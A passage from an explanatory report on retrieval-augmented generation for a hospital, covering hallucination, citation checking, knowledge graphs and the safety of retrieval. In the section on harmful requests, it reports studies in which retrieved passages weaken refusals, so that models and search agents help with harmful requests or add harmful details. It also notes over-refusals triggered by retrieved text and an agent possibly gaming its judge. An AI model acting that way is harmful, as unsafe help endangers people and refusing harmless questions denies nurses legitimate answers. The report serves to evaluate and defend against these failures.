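If the collection is small, the hospital could put all of it in the context window with every question. It then wouldn't have to search the collection, which can miss a passage, or split the documents, which can separate a rule from its exception.

Putting the whole collection in the model's input takes much more computation as the collection grows, because standard attention needs roughly four times as much for an input twice as long. Large archives don't fit in the input. Guruprakash and Krithika give one million tokens as the limit for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, while Wang and colleagues' smallest collection has 1.7 million tokens and their largest 601 million. Yang and colleagues add that models use long inputs unreliably when the relevant evidence is buried in them. A formulary of a few hundred pages might fit, but a hospital should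 still check whether the model finds a dose in the middle as reliably as one at the start.

### Practice in 2026

Guruprakash and Krithika call RAG the default for companies whose models must answer questions about private documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that research has moved from a single search towards agents that search repeatedly. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), now teaches both. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex search files directly. For large company archives, Wang and colleagues recommend starting with BM25 and adding an agent for questions that need many documents. Their advice is based on a single synthetic archive, but BM25 is cheap enough for a hospital to try first.

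### What retrieval offers that training does not

The clearest advantage of retrieval is that changing the documents updates the information a model can use, without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave the same model a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other and asked who held each office.

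| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct for 2016 | Correct for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the documents changed the answers without the retraining needed to change a dose learned through fine-tuning. The model tested was small, and a larger one with firmer knowledge of its own might follow the documents less closely.

Retrieval also allows access control. Software can record who may read each document and remove forbidden passages before the model receives them, so a ward nurse and a psychiatrist can use the same model but search different records. The removal has to happen first because a model may reveal a record in its input despite instructions to keep it private. Weights can't be restricted by user in this way, because everyone who uses the model uses all of them. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to keep dual-use biology in a restricted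 database relies on this difference.

Deletion is simpler too. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can remove the record and its index entries, and later searches can't return it. Nobody can find and delete one patient's record in a model's weights in the same way. But removing the record doesn't erase the patient's information from saved conversations, or anything the model learned about the patient in training.

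Retrieval also gives readers a source they can check. Lewis and colleagues point out that people can read and edit an index made of plain text. A nurse who doubts a dose can compare it with the formulary page, and a pharmacist who finds a misprint there can correct it for everyone.

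## How far retrieval makes answers accurate

Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate, but systems that search good collections still give wrong answers and cite documents that don't support them. Some errors come from the search and others from how the model uses the results, and the two kinds need different fixes.

### Finding the passage and using it

Suppose a search succeeds when it returns everything the model needs to give the true answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

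P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct | found) + P(not found) × P(correct | not found)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second half of the formula matters because a model can still answer from its weights, or guess, when the search fails.

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital's search finds the right passage for 80% of nurses' questions, and the model then behaves as follows:

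| Search result | Share of questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage found | 80% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Right passage not found | 20% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| All questions | 100% | 84% | 12.2% | 3.8% |

The search fails on only a fifth of the questions, but those questions produce about three quarters of the wrong answers. If the hospital improved its search to find the right passage 90% of the time, correct answers would rise to 89.5% and wrong ones would fall to 8.1%. The hospital could instead train the model to abstain more when the passage is missing. If the model then answered 20% of the questions with a missing passage correctly and 10% wrongly, the overall rates would be 80% correct and 5.2% wrong, which is fewer of both than with the better search. Even a perfect search would leave accuracy at 95%, because the model sometimes misreads a passage.

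The formula assumes that the question is correct, but questions can contain errors too. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about a 2026 test of models with search on BBC news stories, points out that a mistaken name in a question makes a correct answer harder to reach. For example, a nurse who confuses two similar drug names could get an accurate answer about the wrong drug.

Retrieval works best when a question has one short answer that a single page states outright. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered only 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from its weights. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 reaches 95.1% with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so little room for improvement remains. Longer answers to harder questions are much less reliable.

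### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers need current, correctly cited sources, so companies have sold retrieval to them as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, for instance, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

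The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. The rest were about simple facts or contained a false assumption. They ran the test between March and May 2024 and marked the answers by hand.

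They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without citing a source. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
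|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong almost half the time. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which don't contain many of the answers. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include an error.

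The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. Westlaw often found a relevant case but described it incorrectly. In one answer, it gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. By the formula above, Lexis+ AI would gain more from better search, and Westlaw from a model that makes fewer reasoning errors. These causes are partly guesswork, because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received.

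The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers would encounter errors in ordinary work. The products have also changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The results still refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination, which the test was designed to check.

### Web search on medical and other specialist questions

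HalluHard tests newer models and includes medicine. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, and call for open-ended answers, as in a written exam. One asks how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer and how this informs their use.

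A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. Software then extracts individual claims from the answers, looks for the cited source, and reads its full text where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source can't be found or doesn't support it. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields that require citations and checked up to five claims per answer.

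The table gives hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search. The programming column counts whole answers that contain an error, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, while the other columns count single claims.

| Model | Medicine | Research | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
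| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning version | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average error rate and cut its error rate in medicine by about two thirds, but Claude did slightly worse in programming with it. Search helped GPT-5.2 less than Claude in medicine and didn't help it at all in law.

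Without search, Claude has to cite sources from memory, and the test counts a true statement with an invented source as a hallucination. The 85.6% for medicine may therefore include true statements, and part of the improvement with search comes from giving the model real sources to cite. Because the test measures groundedness, it can't show how much more often the statements themselves were true with search.

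On the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that with search, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A model can easily find a paper's title and address through search, but the details may be deep inside a PDF that it can't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, which may explain why Claude's sources supported its content more often.

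In the fields that required citations, models also hallucinated more in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again. A model reads its own earlier answers along with everything else in its context window. If it gives a nurse an unsupported dose at the start of a conversation, it reads that dose alongside the passages from the formulary when it writes later answers.

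The automatic judge agreed with two human markers on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. That is close enough to trust the large improvements, but small differences between models may be noise. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better, given how much scores on AA-Omniscience rose over the following year. However, that test allowed no documents, so it doesn't show whether models have become better at reading them.

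### When the passages don't contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) directly separated search failures from reading failures. They call retrieved passages sufficient if the passages contain enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. For example, if the question is which country a patient lives in, a passage that says the patient lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that the patient took a train from Paris to Marseille.

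This definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so software can apply it while a system is in use. With written instructions and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three public test sets. In MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine several facts, the passages supplied with the test were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

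Better search can't fix some errors, because models made mistakes even when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer. In these cases, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the necessary arithmetic.

When the retrieved passages did not contain enough information to answer a question, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Often the answer or a missing step came from their training, and some questions were easier to guess because they had only two possible answers. But the models also gave many wrong answers when they should have abstained.

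Retrieval seems to make models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of this drop is welcome, because the passages allowed the models to answer more questions correctly. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any passage, useful or not, makes a model more confident. If so, a nurse who asks about a drug missing from the formulary could be more likely to get an invented dose from a model with retrieval than from one without it.

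The simplest remedy, making the system abstain whenever the passages are insufficient, would discard the correct answers that models give in such cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct with a smaller model's judgement of whether the passages are sufficient. A simple statistical model turns the two into a risk score, and the system withholds answers that score above a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The smaller model's judgement added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where Gemma was wrong so often that its own confidence worked just as well alone.

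A hospital might still prefer the simple rule, because if the model gives a dose from memory, a nurse has no page to check it against, even if the dose is correct.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A model sometimes receives a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training. The model should follow the passage if, for example, a hospital has just changed a dose, and reject it if the dose is a misprint, but it can't distinguish the two cases.

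In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured what models do in both situations. They wrote 1,294 questions, of which 249 asked for drug doses listed in UpToDate, a medical reference. They asked each question first without a document and then with the relevant text, sometimes with the correct value altered. They altered doses by multiplying the true number by factors from 0.1 to 10.

Retrieval is meant to correct a model's wrong answers, and it mostly did. When a model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, the models followed the document 79% to 90% of the time. But GPT-4o also followed the document 61% of the time when the document was wrong and its own answer was right. Claude 3 Opus did best, adopting the false value in 31% of such cases.

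Models were more likely to reject large errors in a document than small ones. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 from memory. It changed its answer to 30 when the document gave the correct figure and to 45 when the document gave 45, but it kept to 20 when the document gave 300. So a model might well reject a formulary's misprint of 400 milligrams for 40 but accept 60. Models sometimes accepted even tenfold errors. GPT-4o, for example, accepted an Olympic skating record that had been altered to ten times the real one.

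The models also followed documents more readily when they had given their own answers a low probability. This helps when the document is correct, but it leaves the least protection against errors in the document for rare drugs, where a model's memory is weakest and staff are least likely to notice a wrong number. If a hospital tells its model to use only the supplied passages, it probably weakens this protection too, but the model should be quicker to adopt a dose that the hospital has actually changed.

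### Distracting passages and training to read documents

Searches also return passages that are on the right subject but don't help. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus four more passages similar to the question, overall accuracy fell. The models adopted the false value in the altered document less often, but they more often gave an answer that matched neither the document nor their memory.

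Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare a model for this, because its examples contain questions and answers but no documents. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on examples that resemble the input it will receive from a search, each with a question and several documents. In most examples, one document holds the answer and the others are distractors. The target answer quotes the useful sentence word for word, reasons from it, and states the conclusion. A pharmacist's example might pair a question about paracetamol with the acetaminophen and ibuprofen passages, and the target answer would quote only from the acetaminophen passage.

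The table shows Llama-2-7B's results on three tests. PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one document, and the Hugging Face test involves writing working code based on documentation.

| Training and input | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, no documents | 56.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
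| No further training, with documents | 58.8% | 0.03% | 26.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no documents | 59.7% | 6.4% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with documents | 71.6% | 4.4% | 42.6% |
| RAFT, with documents | 73.3% | 35.3% | 74.0% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, adding documents improved the model's score on the medical questions but lowered its scores on the other two tests, because it had learned to answer from memory and handled the extra text badly. RAFT corrected this, but it added less than two percentage points in medicine, where Zhang and colleagues think the yes-or-no format left little room for improvement. The near-zero scores in the first two rows exaggerate RAFT's advantage over the original model because they mostly reflect answers in the wrong style.

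One part of the method could be harmful in a hospital. To make the model memorise answers, Zhang and colleagues removed the document that holds the answer from a share of the training examples but kept the correct answer as the target. This teaches the model to answer when its documents don't support an answer, and a memorised dose will be wrong once the formulary changes. The best share also has to be found by trial. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025), which uses RAFT as a baseline, tried six values from 0% to 100% and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out data.

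A hospital could instead train the model to answer "the documents don't say" on those examples. Joren and colleagues tried something similar by replacing some training answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the passages were insufficient to answer the question. The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

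### Citations that don't support the claim

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial at Bloomberg, the financial data company, in which 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to an assistant with standard retrieval during ordinary office work. The assistant sometimes invented web addresses that looked like real company pages. It also cited real documents that didn't contain the claim, which the researchers call citation drift. Other citations were correct but pointed to documents so long that employees struggled to find the relevant sentence.

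Asking the models to cite more often didn't help. The researchers tested two Llama models on about 500 of the employees' questions. With a simple request for citations, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger one's cited a page that the search hadn't returned. With an instruction to cite a source after every sentence, these shares rose to 54% and 23%, apparently because the models wrote the required citations whether or not they had a source.

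Their solution checks the evidence before the model writes its answer:

1. The model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and records where each came from.
2. Software divides each copied passage into every possible run of five consecutive words and calculates what share of these runs also appears in the cited document.
3. If the share is above 70%, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the software keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the citation, or drops the passage if it finds no match.
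4. The model writes its answer from the surviving passages, and the user can click on a citation to see the exact words highlighted in the source.

With this method, neither model cited a page outside the search results. Compared with the simple request, the method raised the share of answers that cited at least one document chosen by the company's experts from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger one. The answers also stayed much closer to the sources' wording. In the larger model's answers, 98% of the runs of ten consecutive words appeared in the cited documents, up from 32%.

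Matching words is a crude test of support, however. Suppose the model copies a 60-word passage correctly except that it writes a dose as 400 instead of 40. The passage contains 56 runs of five words, and at most five of them contain the wrong number. At least 51, or 91%, still match, so the software keeps the passage despite the wrong dose. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination to Truth* that text can overlap heavily with a source and still be factually incorrect. Kabra and colleagues rely on models copying text almost perfectly, so such errors should be rare. A stricter rule for numbers would be easy to add, and a separate checker model can compare meanings instead of words. The highlighting also helps, because a nurse who clicks on the citation will see the formulary's own figure.

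A tool can also mislead by leaving citations out. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that its database marks as bad law. The reader would then get no source for the statements that most need checking.

### Why a grounded answer can be false

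All these methods make answers match the documents more closely, but none corrects errors in the documents. The formulary page with the misprinted 400 milligrams would even count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because it contains a plausible answer.

Documents can also mislead without containing an error. Magesh and colleagues describe a Lexis+ AI answer about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. It cited a real case that no court had overturned and that accurately described the law at the time. But the ruling that the case described was overruled by the Supreme Court in 2022. Magesh and colleagues therefore count a citation as grounded only if the source is valid law for the question, which is stricter than the usual meaning. A superseded clinical guideline causes the same problem, so a hospital could require that the cited page be current and apply to the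 patient.

Public leaderboards need the same care. Vectara ranks models only on groundedness, which is how consistent their text is with the facts they are given, and it has replaced its old test with a larger and harder one. Google's FACTS leaderboard covers factual accuracy more broadly. The best models got about a third of its facts wrong, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, but that article is an AI-generated summary and may contain errors.

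A hospital can measure the difference on its own questions by having its pharmacists mark each answer twice, once against the retrieved pages and once against the dose they know to be correct. An answer that doesn't match the pages suggests a problem with the model. If an answer matches the pages but gives the wrong dose, that suggests somebody needs to correct, replace or remove a page.

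## How retrieval changes responses to harmful requests

Retrieval can make a model answer harmful requests that it would refuse without retrieval, even when the retrieved documents are harmless. A hospital that connects a model to its formulary to get more accurate doses may therefore make the model less safe, and checking the doses won't reveal this.

### The Bloomberg experiment

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. The questions came from nine public test sets and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered every question under three conditions: with no documents; with five Wikipedia paragraphs, chosen by a BM25 search, and instructions to use only those; and with the same paragraphs but permission to use its own knowledge as well. The researchers used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier,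 to judge the answers.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given retrieved documents, and most of them gave many more unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's unsafe-response rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing it to use its own knowledge made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed and was the safest model with documents.

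The researchers assumed that a model should never answer these questions. They concede that this depends on the setting, since a legal research tool is supposed to answer legal questions.

### How harmless passages lead to unsafe answers

An and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that Wikipedia contains harmful information, by having two language models check the passages. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one passage in it, which happened for only 5.3% of the questions. The table shows how often some of the tested models gave unsafe answers in each case.

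| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The overall rate for Llama 3 8B is the average of its rates with safe and unsafe passages, weighted by how often the search returned each:

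P(unsafe answer) = 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 = 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092

Safe passages therefore account for 0.075 of the 0.092, or 82% of the unsafe answers, because safe sets were 18 times as common as unsafe ones. An unsafe set was still four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer. The rate of unsafe answers was 7.9% with safe passages and 0.3% with none, which is the more worrying comparison.

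A passage counted as unsafe only if both models flagged it, so they may have missed some unsafe ones, but this is unlikely to explain the result. If safe passages had no effect, and the missed ones were as dangerous as those the models caught, about 24% of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe. The researchers also read a sample of the passages and found that the method worked well.

A review of some of the unsafe answers the model gave when the retrieved passages were safe found two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it used a passage on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its training, despite instructions to use only the passages. It had not revealed these details when it answered without passages.

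Even a single retrieved passage changed the models' behaviour significantly, so reducing the number of passages doesn't solve the problem. More passages did tend to make unsafe answers more common.

### Why Gemma only looked safe

Gemma 7B seems to be an exception, because it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with safe passages than with no passages. An and colleagues explained this by testing the models on 445 harmless questions, along with passages that contained the answers. Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, often because it failed to find the relevant information in the passages. No other model declined more than 4.7%.

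Gemma looked safe because it was bad at using documents for any purpose. A hospital that compared only unsafe-response rates might choose such a model and then find that it couldn't give a nurse a dose stated in a retrieved document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% of the harmless questions correctly, more than any other model, so poor use of documents doesn't explain its low unsafe-response rate.

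### Why refusals may not carry over to documents

An and colleagues suspect that refusal training doesn't carry over to summarising documents. Developers mostly train models to refuse direct questions, whereas a retrieval system asks the model to combine information from several sources. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* showed that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that begins by summarising a passage may already be past the point where it would have refused.

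If this explanation is right, refusals should also fail in other tasks that involve documents. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested nine leading models on harmless tasks that contained harmful text. When the task was translation, the models responded harmfully to an average of 51% of the harmful texts. Explicit instructions to check for safety substantially reduced this rate. The result fits the explanation, although some of these translations could be legitimate, such as when a hospital needs to understand a threatening letter.

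Another possible cause is the length of the input, because most safety training uses short prompts. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this on five newer open models. They asked 346 harmful questions, which Claude had written from Wikipedia articles, with no passages, passages that included the answer, passages on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless passages. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer, so lower is safer.

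| Model | No passages | With the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model was safest with random passages, so longer input alone can't explain the unsafe responses. Passages that contained the answer reduced safety the most, much as documents restored the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out of the pre-training data.

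The results for passages on the same topic only partly support the Bloomberg finding. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, which used automated judges to rate harmfulness, Qwen gave harmful answers clearly more often with these passages than with no passages, and Phi-4 slightly more often. The other three models gave harmful answers about as often or less often.

This test may underestimate the problem, though. Many of its questions ask for a specific fact from one article, and a model that doesn't know the fact can't reveal it. Models also often abstained instead of refusing, by replying that the documents didn't contain the answer. For example, Phi-4 refused one question without documents because the act was harmful. With random documents, it replied that the documents were about gardening and didn't mention the subject. That reply offers no protection once somebody adds a document that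 contains the answer.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that topic had a stronger effect. Eight open models received 320 harmful requests along with real web pages, and GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page and 1.72 with a page on an unrelated subject. It rose to 2.25 with a page that opposed the harmful act and to 2.91 with one that directly enabled it.

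A page that warns against an act can still make a model more likely to help with it. The models' answers often included harmful details that were not on the page, and the models refused again when the researchers masked the words related to the topic. This suggests that the page prompts the model to use harmful knowledge it already has, the second pattern An and colleagues described.

The order in which the model fetched the page and received the harmful request also mattered. In the basic setup, it received the request and the page's address together. When it first fetched the page in response to a neutral request and then received the harmful one, the average score across all the relevant pages fell from 2.66 to 2.44, removing about a quarter of the increase over having no page. The model's task therefore explains some of the effect, but the page's topic seems to matter more.

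Errors by the automated judges could also have contributed to the rise, especially as An and colleagues judged the answers with a single classifier, and documents can mislead checker models too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three such classifiers. Agreement between the classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud as unsafe, while another flagged 16.2%. But all three showed broadly the same trends across the four conditions. An exact figure such as 9.2% is therefore uncertain, but judging errors probably don't explain the whole rise from 0.3%.

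### Search agents and newer models

The Bloomberg test ran a single search for every question, so it doesn't cover search agents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models alone and as agents. On one set of harmful requests, a small Qwen model refused 96% on its own and 68% when it could search Wikipedia. With web search, it refused 55% or 82%, depending on the agent software. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell less, from 96% to between 85% and 89%.

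Instructing Qwen to consider safety before searching and answering brought its refusal rate back up to between 77% and 85%. In a separate test on a Llama model, a single retrieved document reduced refusals, and better search made little difference.

Yu and colleagues also claim that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have been deliberately altered to remove their refusals. The refusal rates they report support this claim for some questions about social bias. On harmful requests, however, every uncensored model refused less often than the agents built on its safety-trained version.

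A model that chooses when to search can be safer than one given retrieved passages for every request. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to 14.3% of them without retrieval, 51.0% when software always retrieved passages, and 27.3% as an agent that chose whether to search. The agent's rate rose to 36.3% after training that rewarded it only for correct answers to ordinary questions. A Qwen model twice the size was about as safe when it acted as an agent as it was without retrieval, but retrieving passages for every request still doubled its rate of unsafe answers.

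*Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that write long research reports complied with harmful requests much more often than the same models did alone. Internal signs of refusal also weakened when a model received the request as a research task. The size of the effect is hard to judge because it depends on how refusals are counted. For one agent, 77% of the answers contained no familiar refusal phrase, but a judge model classified only 10% as non-refusals.

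The effect also appears in commercial models but is often small. Nawal and colleagues tested six of them with pages that opposed the harmful act. The average score rose by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model. Those three still refused most of the requests outright.

These results show that the problem persists in models newer than those in the Bloomberg test, but none of the retrieval studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

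### Training refusals with search included

If refusals fail because safety training leaves out retrieval, training a model to refuse while it can search should help. Zhan and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harmful requests. A safe answer to a harmful request earned 1 to 4 points, depending on how helpful it was, and an unsafe answer lost 1.5. The agent also received a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one.

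The 7-billion-parameter agent's unsafe-response rate fell from 36.3% to 0.2%, and it answered as many trivia questions correctly as before. The rate for a 3-billion-parameter version fell by a smaller proportion, from 63.5% to 15.0%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agent learned to handle documents safely. The agent ran searches in response to 68.6% of the harmful requests before safety training and only 4.9% afterwards, so it mostly avoided the situation in which refusals fail. The researchers also didn't test whether the same safety training without search would have worked as well. The same language model judged the answers in training and in the test, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

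Removing unsafe passages from the search results had a smaller effect, lowering the rate of unsafe answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%. This would be expected if most unsafe answers occur when the retrieved passages are harmless. Someone could also tamper with the document collection. Records of where each document came from and who approved it can help keep altered files out, but they can't stop a model from misusing a genuine document.

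Retrieved text can also make a model refuse a harmless question. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines how harmful passages can cause this. For example, a nurse who asks how to treat an overdose might get a refusal because the search also returned a page about deliberate poisoning. A hospital should therefore test both harmful requests and harmless questions like the nurse's, with retrieval switched on and using its own documents.

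## Linking text to structured knowledge bases

A pharmacist can check the dose in an answer from memory or a reference, but software needs the correct dose recorded in a form it can look up and a way to tell which entry a sentence refers to.

### Graphs, ontologies and codes

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. One triple might be (paracetamol, maximum daily adult dose, 4 g) and another (paracetamol, relieves, fever). Triples that share a name form a network, so software can go from a drug to the conditions it treats, and from there to other drugs for the same conditions.

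An ontology defines the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate. If it lists amoxicillin as a kind of penicillin, software can apply a warning about all penicillins to amoxicillin. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with more than 300,000 concepts, records, for example, that viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia and that it affects the lungs.

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is simpler. It sorts diagnoses into categories so that hospitals can count and bill for them. In the tenth edition, the first letter of a code gives a broad group, the first three characters give a category, such as M54 for back pain, and any further characters make the diagnosis more specific. The American version, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes. American hospitals use another system, CPT, to bill for procedures.

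A hospital can use a structured knowledge base at three points. Before the model answers, software can look up facts and add them to the input. While the model writes, software can restrict it to entries that exist. Afterwards, software can compare the answer with the entries. All three usually depend on entity linking, which means matching a name in the text to the right entry. This can be difficult because a word like "cold" can mean an infection or a temperature.

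### Supplying facts from a graph

If the hospital already has a record for each drug, software can link "paracetamol" in the nurse's question to the acetaminophen record and copy its maximum dose into the context window. But most of a hospital's knowledge is in prose. In graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, a language model typically extracts triples from the documents and software assembles them into a graph. For each question, software finds the names in it and follows their relations in the graph to connected facts and passages. A question about painkillers for a patient on warfarin could lead to a page on ibuprofen and bleeding, even if that page shares few words with the question.

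Results for graph-based retrieval have been disappointing so far. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports that GraphRAG often fails to beat ordinary retrieval, but adds that earlier tests were a poor guide because their questions were too simple and their documents not specialised enough. *LinearRAG* (2025) compared the methods on a benchmark made for graphs. Two graph methods, LightRAG and HippoRAG, found somewhat more of the evidence needed than ordinary retrieval did, but only 37% to 55% of their retrieved context was relevant, compared with 63% for ordinary retrieval. For instance, a question about the effects of climate change might bring back passages on economic policy because the graph weakly links the two topics. *LinearRAG* proposes a rival method, so its researchers had a reason to look for faults in the existing ones.

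A knowledge graph that a model extracts from documents can contain the model's misreadings, so a record that a pharmacist has checked is a safer source for drug doses.

### How well models assign medical codes

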